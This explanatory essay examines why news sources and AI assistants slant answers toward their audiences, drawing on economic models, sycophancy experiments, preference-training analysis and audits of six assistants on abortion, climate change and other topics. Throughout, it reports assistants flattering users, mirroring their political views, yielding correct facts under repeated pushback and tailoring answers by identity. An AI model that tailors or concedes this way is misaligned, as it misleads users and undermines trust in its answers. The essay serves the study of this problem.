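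Mutual discipline can make a claim credible in public when it would not be in private, and subversion can make a claim that would be credible in private lose credibility in public. For an example of subversion, suppose honesty brings the speaker a gain of 1 from the first listener in every situation, but a loss of 2 from the second listener in one of them. The first listener could believe him in private, but neither listener could fully trust what he said in public.

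More recent models change what the speaker needs from the audience. *Going Public* (2026) models a group that decides together about a project somebody has tested. For any given test, public messages can produce every outcome that private messages can, so the project's promoter does at least as well by speaking publicly. Private messages allow more flexibility but are less credible.

*Persuading part of an audience* (2019) considers a sender who needs only some of her listeners to agree, as a candidate in an election does. Public messages can persuade only everyone or no one, and under the model's assumptions they leave listeners' beliefs unchanged. Private messages can convey information because the sender doesn't need to win over every listener. An AI company's situation differs because it gains or loses with each user separately. Its motives add up across users, as they do across audiences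 for Farrell and Gibbons's speaker, so a shared answer to a mixed audience can restrain it.

### Competing assistants that commit to a policy

In *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) argue that personalization can protect users. They model AI companies that want to steer people towards particular actions, as a drug maker might with an assistant that recommends treatments. Each company commits to a policy for answering, and users then choose among the companies. In the personalized version, a company can adopt a different policy for each user, who sees only the policies offered to her. In the anonymous version, each company has one public policy for everyone.

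The main condition is that some combination of the companies' interests matches each user's interests. In an invented example, two drug makers each gain 1 when a patient gets the right treatment and another 1 when she buys their product. She always buys from one of them, so their combined payoff rises only when her treatment improves. If both gave her poor advice, better advice would raise their combined payoff, so at least one company would gain from offering it. She would then choose that company, so the poor advice could not last.

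If each company must use a single policy for all users, the better advice also reaches other users, and the company may dislike how they use it. Collina and colleagues construct a case in which the companies therefore reveal almost nothing to anyone, even though the condition still holds. Personalization also still protects existing users when a new user arrives, whatever the new user's preferences, whereas under a single policy the arrival can leave everyone worse off.

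They tested the condition using opinion surveys, with demographic groups as the users and language models as the companies. Combinations of the models' interests approximated most groups' interests well, and adding models improved the fit, though some groups remained harder to match. These results support the condition on the companies' interests, but they didn't test whether competition produces good advice.

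The result differs from the reputation account because companies in the model keep to policies that users can evaluate before choosing. Collina and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that training a model takes a long time and users can try several to see which helps them most. That is reasonable when people can tell whether the help worked, but when a political claim is never settled, trying an assistant may only show users how often it agrees with them. The result also requires competition. Collina and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a single sender with private messages can exploit each listener separately.

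### Users of assistants that flatter

Models of sycophancy usually assume an assistant that already agrees too much and examine how it affects its users' beliefs. Batista and Griffiths prove that users learn nothing from the flattery on average. The running example can illustrate this result. A user thinks a claim is 70 percent likely, and each piece of evidence is right 80 percent of the time. She states the claim as her view with probability 0.7 and its opposite with probability 0.3. The assistant then invents evidence that would be typical if her stated view were true.

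She then sees evidence for the claim with probability 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 0.62, and raises her belief to 0.90. Otherwise she sees evidence against it and lowers her belief to 0.37. Her average belief afterwards is 0.62 × 0.90 + 0.38 × 0.37, which is still 0.70. If the claim were false, real evidence would have lowered the average to 0.48. Repeating the exchange doesn't change the average, and the facts don't affect which view an individual user becomes surer of.

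Chandra and colleagues tested whether chatbots mislead users by agreeing with them or merely by making false statements. They compared their flattering chatbot with one that made up evidence at random. The random chatbot also misled some trusting users, but the flattering one convinced more of them of the false belief at every rate tested. When a user drifts towards a false belief, she states it more often, and the flattering chatbot then gives her more support for it, whereas random fabrications don't depend on what she says.

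Flattery is usually worse than random fabrication even for users who know that a chatbot may flatter them. This reverses when at least 80 percent of responses are unreliable, because constant agreement is easier to notice than constant nonsense. Chandra and colleagues compare these users to a judge who knows a prosecutor's strategy. The prosecutor can still win more convictions by choosing what evidence to produce.

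Both models compare a flattering assistant with an impartial one, but people may be choosing between a flattering assistant and none. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports an experiment in which a sycophantic chatbot made participants' behaviour less polarized on average. A version instructed to be more sycophantic reduced errors on factual tasks less than the ordinary version, although the difference was not always significant, and it increased people's confidence more. These results are consistent with the models' conclusion that extra flattery is harmful. They also show that a chatbot can flatter its users and still tell them something useful, which Batista and Griffiths's purely flattering assistant never does.

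### Comparing the predictions

The table compares the models when each user can get different news or answers. The entries for reputation and taste include the extensions to individual users.

| Model | What the source seeks | What users know about its policy | Predicted slant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gentzkow and Shapiro | Reputation for accuracy | They may suspect slant but can't see the evidence behind an answer | Towards each user's belief, unless feedback is likely enough |
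| Mullainathan and Shleifer | Payment from readers who enjoy agreement | They know the policy before they buy | Towards each user's belief |
| Hu and colleagues | Attention | They know how the company selects news | Usually towards a partisan's own side, with rare strong news against it |
| Wu | Clicks | They know how the platform chooses headlines | Against the user's belief |
| Collina and colleagues | Influence over users' actions | They see the policies offered to them | Little, if companies compete and their combined interests match the user's |
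| Chandra and colleagues | No stated goal; it agrees at a fixed rate | Some assume it is impartial, others estimate how often it flatters | Towards whatever view the user states |
| Batista and Griffiths | No stated goal; it draws examples from the user's hypothesis | They assume its examples are a fair sample | Towards whatever hypothesis the user states |

Knowing the policy helps users only if they want accurate news and can act on what they know. In the models of Hu and colleagues, Wu, and Collina and colleagues, users can refuse news that doesn't help them, and personalization can make the news more useful. Readers in Mullainathan and Shleifer's model also know the policy, but they buy slanted news because they like it. In the reputation model, even a fully suspicious user can't tell which of the answers she gets misreport the evidence.

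Quick feedback would help separate these explanations. If users always learned the truth the next day, a source that cared only about its reputation would stop slanting. News for busy partisans would remain skewed, and so would news for readers who enjoy agreement, unless being proved wrong hurt the source. A click-maximizing platform would keep showing people headlines that contradict their beliefs, since they would still want to know the answer before they voted.

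## Whether users reward agreement, and how their approval shapes a model

In both the reputation and taste models, people reward a source for agreeing with them, either because they take agreement as a sign of accuracy or because they enjoy it. Researchers have tested this assumption with AI assistants. People rate an assistant lower when it contradicts them, but on political questions they seem to like a balanced answer at least as much as a partisan one.

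### Ratings of assistants that agree

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 2,405 Americans in three experiments about personal conflicts. In the first two, participants imagined that they had written a Reddit post describing a dilemma and asking whether they had behaved badly. Other Reddit users had judged the original poster to be in the wrong, but participants didn't know that. Each participant read a reply that either endorsed or criticized the behaviour. In the third experiment, 800 participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight turns with a chatbot that either took their side or didn't.

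Participants preferred the chatbot that took their side. On seven-point scales, they rated its answers 9 to 15 percent higher in quality and said they were 13 percent more likely to come back to it. They also trusted its ability 6 to 8 percent more and its integrity 6 to 9 percent more. After the live conversations, they felt 25 percent more in the right than participants whose chatbot had criticized them, and were 10 percent less willing to make amends.

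The reputation theory predicts the higher trust in the chatbot's ability. Participants often called the flattering chatbots "objective", "fair" or "honest". But someone who enjoys an answer may rate everything about it more highly, so the taste theory could explain these results too. Nobody learned afterwards who had been in the wrong, so the experiments can't show whether later evidence would remove the reward for agreement.

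The experiments also had no neutral reply to compare with, because Cheng and colleagues found that people often read neutral replies as approval. The results therefore measure the gap between agreeing with a user and contradicting her, called D in the reputation model. They don't show what a chatbot gains by agreeing instead of staying neutral.

Rathje, Ye and colleagues studied political conversations in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. Their three experiments included roughly 3,000 people in total, according to Particle.news' *New Studies Find Sycophantic Chatbots Boost User Certainty as Disempowerment Cases Rise*. Brief conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while a disagreeable chatbot had the opposite effect. People saw the sycophantic chatbot as unbiased and the disagreeable one as highly biased.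 PsyPost reported the work as a preprint that had not yet been peer reviewed.

Rathje and colleagues also separated the effects of two parts of sycophancy. Presenting one-sided facts made attitudes more extreme, while validating the user made the conversation enjoyable. If that is right, a company could please its users with warmth and praise alone, and slanting the facts would add little to their enjoyment.

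In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared four versions of the model GPT-5.4-mini. One had no special instructions. An "objective" version was instructed to judge claims on their merits and remain respectful, a third to be mildly sycophantic, and a fourth to be strongly sycophantic. Two hundred Americans each talked with one version about three policies: stronger content moderation on social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics.

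On five-point scales, participants rated the objective version 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the version without instructions. They rated the objective version 3.66 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the strongly sycophantic version. But neither sycophantic version did significantly better than the one without instructions. With about 50 people per version, the study was large enough to detect the objective version's lower ratings but could have missed a small advantage for the sycophantic versions.

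The ordinary version was already quite agreeable. On three sets of two-option questions in which the user first stated a view, it chose the user's answer 72 to 80 percent of the time, compared with about half for a model unaffected by the user's view. Users may therefore penalize contradiction but give little extra approval for more flattery. If so, a company whose product already agrees with people most of the time would have no incentive to make it more sycophantic, but would still risk losing users' approval by making it less so.

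People also lost confidence in their own opinion more often with the objective version, in 13.9 percent of discussions compared with 3.6 percent for the ordinary version, but the overall difference between versions became uncertain once Naveed and Fain corrected for the number of tests. The objective version differed in both its tone and how often it disagreed, and they can't say which of these people disliked.

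### Judgements of political answers

Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025) showed Americans answers from 24 language models to 30 political questions, such as whether to abolish the death penalty. Participants compared the anonymous answers in pairs and judged which way they leaned. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 people made 180,126 judgements. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models leaned left.

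Westwood and colleagues then instructed the models to take a neutral stance. The new answers used more ambivalent language, and people saw less slant in them. On average, people also became more interested in using the models again, and Westwood and colleagues reported a modest increase among Republicans.

That increase doesn't by itself show a preference for neutrality. Participants saw most models as left-leaning, so a more neutral answer was also closer to what a typical Republican believes. A Republican who only wanted agreement would have welcomed the same change. Democrats provide a better test because the neutral instruction made the answers agree less with many of them.

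Hall reports in *AI's Political Architecture* that Democrats, Republicans and independents all rated answers judged unslanted highest for quality. Republicans and Democrats also each rated answers slanted toward their own party higher than the other two groups did. Gentzkow and Shapiro's theory predicts this difference between people who read the same report, but it doesn't predict that partisans will prefer a balanced answer to one that favours their side.

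The result could still partly reflect that people like answers they agree with. If people see a chatbot that flatters them as unbiased, as Rathje and colleagues found, some of the answers they call unslanted will be ones they agree with. Participants also saw two answers side by side, which makes one-sidedness easier to notice than in a private conversation. The questions didn't include a user's opinion, so the models had none to agree with. The study shows that people value balance when they can compare answers to a neutral question, but it doesn't test whether they would notice or dislike an answer tailored to their own views.

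People also accept some correction from an assistant. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans talked to ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. The conversations reduced the misconceptions in every group. A short message saying that the model was biased against the participant's party weakened this effect by 28 percent, and also lowered trust in AI and willingness to use it. An assistant that contradicts someone therefore risks less of her trust and willingness to use it when she has no reason to think it is biased against her party.

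None of these studies follows people for months while they learn which answers were right. The studies measure first impressions, but these are also much of what companies collect when they ask users to rate an answer.

### From approval to behaviour

Once a language model has learned to produce text, developers train it to give answers that people prefer. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model writes several answers to the same prompt and a person chooses between them. A second program, called a reward model, learns from many such choices to give each answer a score r. If it works well, the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is

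1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

The developers then adjust the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour. A newer method, direct preference optimization, skips the reward model. It takes pairs of preferred and rejected answers and makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can teach a model to agree with users. Suppose people who hold a mistaken belief each compare an answer that agrees with them and an accurate one that doesn't. One in ten checks the facts and picks the accurate answer. Of the rest, 60 percent pick the answer that agrees with them. That answer then wins 54 percent of the comparisons, which gives it a score 0.16 higher than the accurate one.

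Training that reaches the best balance between score and penalty multiplies the model's original odds of agreeing by e^(0.16/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. With β at 0.1, a common setting, the odds rise about fivefold, so a model that agreed half the time before training would agree 83 percent of the time afterward. Real training usually stops short of this balance, but the example shows how a slight preference among raters can become a strong tendency in a model.

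The raters in the example chose the answer they thought was better, and the developers wanted answers that people prefer. Neither group asked for flattery. If more than one rater in six had checked the facts, the accurate answer would have won, and the same training would have taught the model to be accurate. Checking by raters therefore plays the same role in training that feedback plays in reputation, as long as raters check before they rate.

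Naveed and Fain cite earlier evidence from real preference data that people can prefer answers that agree with the user even when those answers are no more truthful. *Helpful, harmless, honest?*, a critique of training on human feedback, notes that assuming the user is right is an easy way to seem helpful. Sycophancy can also be a side effect of training for other aims. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* compared models before and after training for a warmer style. Both versions answered the same questions with and without a remark such as "I think the answer is X", where X was wrong. This separates sycophancy from ignorance, because a model that doesn't know the answer would get the question wrong even without the remark.

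In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT excessively sycophantic. According to *Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You*, the company acknowledged the problem within days and said it would rely less on short-term feedback and on guesses about what users want.

Whose view a model learns to agree with depends on what the training prompts contain. Suppose the prompts reveal nothing about the raters, a share w of them belongs to the larger camp, and each rater picks the answer that favours their own side 60 percent of the time. The larger camp's answer then wins with probability

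0.5 + 0.1(2w − 1).

The factor 2w − 1 also determined how strongly a newspaper was pulled towards the majority of its readers. With two equal camps the factor is zero, so neither answer has an advantage and training teaches no lean. But if each prompt shows which camp the rater belongs to, training can teach the model to favour each camp's answer in conversations with that camp, where it wins the full 60 percent of comparisons. A politically mixed group of raters therefore restrains slant only if the model can't tell which camp each rater belongs to.

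### Feedback from politically sorted users

So far the raters have all judged the same model. Hall told Stanford Graduate School of Business that companies could instead offer separate models for different political views, which would lower the stakes because no company would seem to be dictating values to everyone. He also wondered whether it would be good for people to choose an AI that tells them only what they already believe. Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026), in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, examine how such models could emerge unplanned. If Democrats and Republicans choose different assistants, and each assistant learns from its own users, the assistants could diverge politically and appeal even more to the people who already use them.

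In a companion experiment, 1,884 Americans judged answers from four AI systems and then chose one to help with questions for which accurate answers earned money. Some saw the systems' real names and others saw neutral labels. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose xAI's Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Anthropic's Claude. The parties' choices differed by 10.3 percentage points in the first task and 19.9 in the later one, in which participants were paid for accuracy. Across the experiment, 71 percent of participants returned to a system they had previously preferred.

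Paying participants for accuracy should have made them less likely to favour a source just because they liked its agreement, so the later gap fits the idea that people consider a like-minded source more accurate. But the gap could also reflect attitudes to brands. Hall reports that in the late summer of 2025, Americans judged Grok's answers the most left-leaning of the major models, yet Republicans in this experiment favoured it. The systems may have changed between the two studies, but Republicans may also have favoured Grok because of its owner, Elon Musk, rather than its answers.

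Törnberg and colleagues tested the effect of feedback by training pairs of identical models on the simulated preferences of opposing audiences. They used OpinionQA, a collection of Pew Research Center survey questions that records how Democrats and Republicans answered. For each of 500 questions that divided the parties, a model wrote eight candidate answers. Fifty simulated users then each chose an answer popular with their party over an unpopular one. The researchers used direct preference optimization, which makes preferred answers more likely, to train one copy of the model on the choices of an audience that was 90 percent Democratic and the other on those of an audience that was 90 percent Republican.

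Törnberg and colleagues tested the copies on 160 new questions that also divided the parties, without telling them who was asking. They repeated the training five times for each of three models. The two copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from Alibaba, chose different answers to 40.9 percent of the questions on average, compared with 20.6 percent for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and 12.1 percent for Mistral-7B, from the French company Mistral. In every run, the copy with the mostly Democratic audience gave answers that were more popular with Democrats, relative to Republicans, than the other copy's answers. If the direction were random, all five runs for a model would go this way only one time in 32.

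The copies differed much less after gentler training, on only 3.1 percent of questions for Qwen and 3.8 percent for Mistral. The effect could also spread to new subjects. Törnberg and colleagues removed all the questions on one subject, such as foreign policy or welfare, from the training data and tested the copies on that subject alone. The Qwen copies still differed on 34 to 40 percent of questions, depending on the prompt format, and the differences followed party lines. For Mistral, a consistent partisan difference appeared mainly on economic policy and welfare. For GPT-OSS, the direction of the difference varied with the subject and the prompt.

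Some of these differences may be due to chance, since two copies trained on the same feedback would also differ. The pooling experiment gives a rough idea of how much is chance. In it, Törnberg and colleagues used an even smaller Qwen model and gradually replaced each audience's feedback with feedback drawn from the whole survey population.

| Share of feedback from the whole population | Questions answered differently by the two copies |
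|---|---|
| 0% | 31.9% |
| 25% | 21.3% |
| 50% | 16.9% |
| 75% | 10.0% |
| 100% | 3.8% |

With full pooling, both copies learned from random samples of the same population, so the remaining 3.8 percent difference is probably close to what chance would produce for this model. A related experiment varied how many simulated users rated each question. The difference between the copies grew from 20.6 percent with 10 users to 26.9 percent with 20 and 32.9 percent with 50, even though the users' views never became more extreme.

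Törnberg and colleagues ran each of these conditions only once. The two experiments had the same set-up when there were 20 users and no pooling, but one gave 26.9 percent and the other 31.9 percent. Differences of about five points may therefore mean little, but the fall from 31.9 to 3.8 percent is much larger.

The simulated users are designed to always prefer an answer that is popular with their party, so the experiment shows how training on partisan preferences affects a model, but it isn't evidence that real users have those preferences. If users preferred balanced answers, as they seemed to in the study by Westwood and colleagues, their ratings could push both copies towards the same balanced answer even if the two audiences were completely separate.

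### When the differences feed on themselves

Törnberg and colleagues used a simulation to follow the process over time. It has 5,000 users, each with a fixed political position between −1 (left) and 1 (right), and four AI models that start near 0. In each round, users tend to choose a model close to their own position, and each model then moves towards the average view of the people who chose it. If z is the model's position and f is the average feedback from its users, its next position is

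z + η(f − z) − λz.

Here η is how strongly the model responds to feedback, and λ is how strongly the developers pull it back towards the centre. In the main simulation, η is 0.05 and λ is 0.01. If its audience stayed the same, a model would settle where the two forces balance, at ηf/(η + λ), which with these values is five-sixths of the way from the centre to its audience's average view. If λ were also 0.05, it would settle halfway.

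Once users also respond to the models' positions, small initial differences between the models tend to grow. A model that starts slightly to the left attracts more left-wing users, learns from them and moves further left. The models' initial and final positions correlated at 0.974. The separation largely disappeared when Törnberg and colleagues shuffled the feedback so that each model learned from randomly chosen users instead of its own.

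The models' initial differences grew only when users cared enough about political fit and the models responded strongly enough to feedback compared with the pull towards the centre. The companion experiment is consistent with a wide range of sensitivity to political fit, because a gap in users' choices could come from strong reactions to small differences or weak reactions to large ones. Within that range, the models' differences grew at some settings but not at others, and the main simulation uses a value near the top of the range.

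The simulation also assumes that people can detect the differences created by partisan feedback and would switch systems because of them, which nobody has tested. The companion experiment shows only that party affects which existing system people choose. The feedback was also artificial. An audience split 90 to 10 is an extreme case, survey options are simpler than conversations, and Törnberg and colleagues changed a small part of each open model rather than running a company's full training process.

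### One model that adapts, or several that differ

A company with users in both parties can respond to partisan feedback without building a separate model for each party. Törnberg and colleagues tested this by training one copy of each model on an equal mixture of Democratic and Republican preferences, this time with the user's party stated in every training prompt. They then asked each model the same questions, once as a user identified as a Democrat and once as a user identified as a Republican.

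| Model | Two copies with opposing audiences | One copy told the user's party |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 40.9% of answers differed | 3–4% differed |
| Mistral-7B | 12.1% differed | 19–24% differed |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 20.6% differed | Effects varied with the prompt format |

Mistral changed least when its whole audience leaned one way but most in response to the individual user's party, and Qwen did the reverse. Törnberg and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of adaptation may substitute for each other. A model that gives each user agreeable answers can serve both parties, so its users have less reason to leave for a partisan rival. Models would then differ less from one another, but each model's answers would vary more from user to user.

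The evidence for this trade-off is thin. It comes mainly from comparing two models, each trained only once for the identity test, and the two tests used somewhat different training settings. A simpler explanation is that Qwen, the smallest of the three models, is worse at learning a rule that depends on who is asking. The two kinds of adaptation could also occur together, if people chose a congenial assistant and it then tailored its answers to them.

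Even so, the test shows that balanced feedback can teach a model to tailor its answers when training reveals which users prefer which answers. Commercial models, which have had far more training, also shift their answers when a user states a political identity, as Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) found in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*.

### Training and concern for reputation

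Preference training and concern for reputation can produce the same slant because both reward whatever people approve of when they don't know the truth. In both cases, the reward for agreement weakens when more people check the answers, and it largely cancels out when people with differing views judge the same answer. A company that trains on its users' ratings could therefore end up with the slant that the reputation model predicts, even if nobody there wants it.

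A newspaper that cares about its reputation considers what readers will think next month, when the truth may be out, but a rating usually records what a user thinks within seconds of reading an answer. If she discovers a month later that the answer was wrong, she may stop using the assistant. Losing users can pressure the company to make the assistant more accurate, but her original approval stays in the training data unless she returns to change it.

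In the reputation model, the source anticipates that readers will discount slanted reports and adjusts its slant until agreeing with them no longer benefits it. Suspicion changes a trained model, by contrast, only if raters act on it by marking down answers that seem too agreeable. Users who can't see that an answer is tailored will keep approving it, and training will keep reinforcing the tailoring.

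A habit of agreeing with users can also persist where it doesn't help a company's reputation. A source that cared about its reputation would be honest about facts that anyone can look up. Naveed and Fain tested their models on factual questions while a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer. The ordinary version ended with the right answer 59.6 percent of the time, compared with 81.9 percent for the version instructed to be objective. The two versions did about equally well on a general knowledge test without such pressure, so the ordinary version seems to have been giving way to the user. Conceding easily checked facts would probably not protect a company's reputation, but a model that had learned to agree with people in general might well do it.

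The difference affects what would reduce slant, because quick feedback might not end a trained habit until the developers changed the training or the instructions. OpenAI's withdrawn update involved both forces. The company said that short-term approval had helped make the model too agreeable, and it reversed the change within days of a public failure. Users could recognize that failure because the flattery was blatant. An answer that leaves out two inconvenient studies for one user and two different ones for another is much less likely to provoke a public complaint.

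## What audits find when the same question comes from different users

To detect tailoring, researchers ask an assistant the same question while posing as different users, keep everything else the same, and compare the answers. Assistants rarely answer the same way twice, so researchers repeat each conversation many times and look for differences too large to be due to chance. They usually measure mirroring, which is how far the assistant's stated position moves towards the user's as the user's revealed identity changes.

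### Six systems on abortion

In July 2026, Timoneda audited OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, xAI's Grok 4.3, Google's Gemma 4, Mistral Small 3.2 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. In the abortion conversations, each scripted user sent seven opening messages that revealed one of five positions, from strongly conservative to strongly liberal. The user then asked whether abortion should be legal and pressed twice for a straight answer, without hinting at the answer they wanted. Other conversations opened with the question, so the system had no information about the user. Timoneda ran 50 conversations for every combination of system, topic and identity, for a total of 7,500 across five topics.

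Two of the audited models, GPT-5.5 and Claude, also served as judges. They decided whether each answer took a position and scored positions from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). An answer that set out both sides and endorsed neither counted as a refusal. The main results were the same when Timoneda used either judge alone.

| System | Took a position with strong liberals | Took a position with strong conservatives | Average position, strong liberals | Average position, strong conservatives |
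|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 90% | 76% | 8.40 | 4.82 |
| DeepSeek | 26% | 16% | 8.21 | 0.09 |
| Mistral | 31% | 9% | 8.35 | 6.65 |
| Grok | 24% | 14% | 4.05 | 0.07 |
| Claude | 5% | 35% | Too few answers | Mixed |
| Gemma | 0% | 0% | None | None |

GPT-5.5 answered nearly everyone and shifted its answers towards each user's views. It typically told strong liberals that abortion should be legal in nearly all cases and offered strong conservatives a compromise. When it knew nothing about the user, its first answers averaged 6.79. From that average, it moved roughly half of the way to the liberal end of the scale for strong liberals and three-tenths of the way to the conservative end for strong conservatives. This is closer to Mullainathan and Shleifer's weighted average, in which a newspaper reports something between the figure and the reader's belief, than to outright confirmation.

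Gemma refused all 900 times. Claude took a position in 35 percent of its answers to strong conservatives and 3 percent of its answers to everyone else. The positions it took with strong conservatives were a mix of liberal and conservative, so the clear difference is in which users it took a position with. Grok refused most users, but the answers it gave leaned conservative. Among the users it answered, strong conservatives got their own view and strong liberals got one slightly to the right of centre.

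When a system usually refuses to take a position, its average depends on the minority of conversations in which it took one, and these may be unusual. DeepSeek, for example, took a position more often with strong liberals than with strong conservatives. To check whether these extra answers could have created the gap between the two groups, Timoneda removed the surplus from the liberal side, first by dropping the highest-scoring answers and then by dropping the lowest. DeepSeek's gap was at least 7.8 points either way. The gap was at least 3.5 points for GPT-5.5, 3.3 for Grok and 1.2 for Mistral, but Claude's could have been zero. Under the much harsher assumption that every refused answer would have been the one that most weakened the result, only GPT-5.5's mirroring on abortion remained.

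A system can also show a slant before it declines to answer. DeepSeek and Mistral declined about three-quarters of the direct questions, after replying to four statements of the user's views. In an exploratory analysis, DeepSeek's replies to the last statement averaged 2.92 for strong conservatives and 6.91 for strong liberals, and Mistral's averaged 3.65 and 8.26. Those replies would give a user a good idea of which side the assistant favored, even if it then said it had no view.

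In its replies to the strong conservative's last statement, Claude partly agreed with the user and partly argued with them. The user had called for a ban with no exceptions, and in every reply Claude argued for exceptions, such as ectopic pregnancy or rape. The replies still averaged 2.97, which looks like agreement, because the judges scored the position Claude arrived at in each reply. If Claude accepted most of a ban and disputed the rest, the reply got a low score.

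### What an average conceals

Most earlier audits gave each system one political score. Comparing these scores can reveal between-model differences, in which different systems give the same user different answers. But opposite answers cancel out within a single score, so it can't reveal within-model differences, in which one system answers different users differently.

Refusals make the problem worse if auditors score them at the midpoint, because a system that refuses most people and closely mirrors the rest then looks much like one that mirrors nobody. When Timoneda scored refusals this way, DeepSeek's mirroring fell from 1.53 points per step of the five-step identity scale to 0.36, Grok's fell from 0.73 to 0.15, and Claude's almost disappeared. GPT-5.5's barely changed, because it seldom refused.

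An average can also stay nearly the same while the treatment of users changes. Timoneda had saved conversations with Grok 3 from February 2026 that used the same abortion script. With refusals scored at the midpoint, Grok 3 averaged 5.10 and Grok 4.3 averaged 4.72, suggesting a slight move to the right. But among answers to strong liberals that took a position, the average fell from 9.24 to 4.41, because the newer version had stopped agreeing with them. Grok 4.3 also took a position in 16 percent of its answers to strong conservatives, up from 1 percent for Grok 3, and these answers still strongly favoured restriction.

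The comparison uses a single judge and few answers, including only 34 from Grok 3 to strong liberals. It also can't show whether xAI intended the change. Nobody can repeat the Grok 3 half, because that model is no longer available.

Grok was also the only system that mirrored users on a subject they hadn't mentioned. At the end of the abortion conversations, the user asked whether people should have free access to guns. When Grok took a position, it replied with a bare "Yes" to strongly anti-abortion users 35 percent of the time and never to users who favoured legal abortion. Timoneda had just asked the system to place the user on a political scale, which would have drawn attention to the user's politics. The result also depends on how bare "Yes" and "No" answers are scored. Claude, as a judge, gave both the same score, and by its scores alone the effect could be due to chance.

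### Trivial, contested and settled questions

Timoneda included a question with nothing at stake, whether pineapple belongs on pizza. All six systems shifted their answers toward the user's opinion. Gemma refused every question about abortion, but its answers about pizza differed by about 7.6 points on a ten-point scale between users who hated pineapple and users who loved it. Claude's answers moved from 4.5 to 8.2. Systems that hold back on politics can therefore follow a user's opinion, but something in their training or instructions stops them on some subjects.

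The systems also differed on Catalan independence, the other contested topic. GPT-5.5's average ranged from 2.80 for strong unionists to 6.95 for strong supporters of independence. DeepSeek, which had refused most questions about abortion, answered about two-thirds of the time here, and its average ranged from 1.74 to 9.81. Claude refused 96 percent of the time, whoever was asking. Grok took a position in 56 percent of its answers to strong unionists and 5 percent of those to strong supporters of independence. It leaned unionist with everyone.

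On climate change, GPT-5.5, Claude, DeepSeek and Mistral gave almost the same answer to everyone. On a scale where 10 means that warming is serious and human-caused, their averages for the strongest sceptics and the strongest believers differed by less than 0.2. When Gemma took a position, it also followed the science, but it took one in only 52 to 58 percent of its answers to sceptics, compared with at least 96 percent for other users. Grok averaged 6.78 with strong sceptics and 8.35 with users who fully accepted the evidence. In 22 to 31 percent of its answers to sceptics, it said that warming was mostly natural and the threat exaggerated.

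A later test on vaccine safety gave similar results. Grok averaged 5.21 with strong sceptics and 3.71 with moderate ones, while most of the other systems stayed close to the scientific consensus with everyone. When asked whether Nazism was evil, no system shifted its answer towards the view of a user who thought history had judged the Nazis too harshly.

Mirroring was strongest on pizza, common on abortion and Catalonia, and rare on climate change. This pattern only appears to support the reputation model's prediction that slant will be rare where the truth comes out. The first three questions have no answer that later evidence could reveal, so strictly speaking the model doesn't apply to them. On climate change, feedback has to convince the particular user. The strong sceptic in Timoneda's script says that scientists get the grants and politicians get the power. Another scientific report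 is unlikely to convince such a person, so a source that cared only about its reputation with that user would have every reason to agree, but four of the six systems didn't.

The reputation model offers a second explanation for their firmness, because slant also disappears when a normal source's evidence is almost never wrong. But in the model, users and the source agree about how good the evidence is, and this user thinks climate science is very poor evidence.

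Developers' rules explain the pattern at least as well. Timoneda argues that a direct answer on abortion can be quoted as the company's own view, that agreeing with everyone may look like manipulation once somebody notices, and that refusing makes the product less useful. Each developer weighs these drawbacks differently. None of them matters on pizza, and on climate change or Nazism the firm answer is also the safe one. This account predicts the same order of topics and also fits the differences between systems. The reputation model can't explain those differences by feedback alone, because the evidence on climate change is equally easy to check whether the user asks Claude or Grok. xAI had presented Grok as an alternative to assistants it considered too progressive, and Timoneda predicted in advance that Grok would accommodate conservatives more than liberals.

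The two explanations overlap, though. A company that worries about being quoted is worrying about its reputation with people outside the conversation. If a journalist might publish any answer, each private answer becomes a little like a common report, and the company has a reason to give answers it could defend to everyone. The audit can't show whether the assistants hold firm because an individual user might find out the truth. To test that, researchers would need politically sensitive facts that users can't easily check and dull facts that they can. The factual test by Naveed and Fain is a small step in this direction. In that test, GPT-5.4-mini often gave way on easily checked questions, which goes against the prediction.

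Another audit found more tailoring on factual subjects. In *AI Pandering* (2026), a preprint that had not been peer reviewed when it appeared, researchers had a language model play users with different politics in conversations with ChatGPT and Grok. The simulated users discussed immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety over several turns without stating their ideology. The assistants moved towards the user's initial viewpoint in 60 to 90 percent of conversations. They also recommended different news sources to different users and expressed different levels of confidence in the same facts. The effect appeared quickly and was strongest for users with extreme views.

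This can be consistent with Timoneda's finding that GPT-5.5 told everyone vaccines are safe, because the two audits measured different things. An assistant can tell every user that vaccines are safe while treating one user's worries as reasonable and another's as a myth, and a score for its overall position would hardly change. The method in *AI Pandering* is more sensitive to such differences, but it gives the auditors less control. A user played by a language model responds to what the assistant says, so users with different views soon ask different questions, which may explain some of the difference between the answers.

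### Labels, opinions and loaded words

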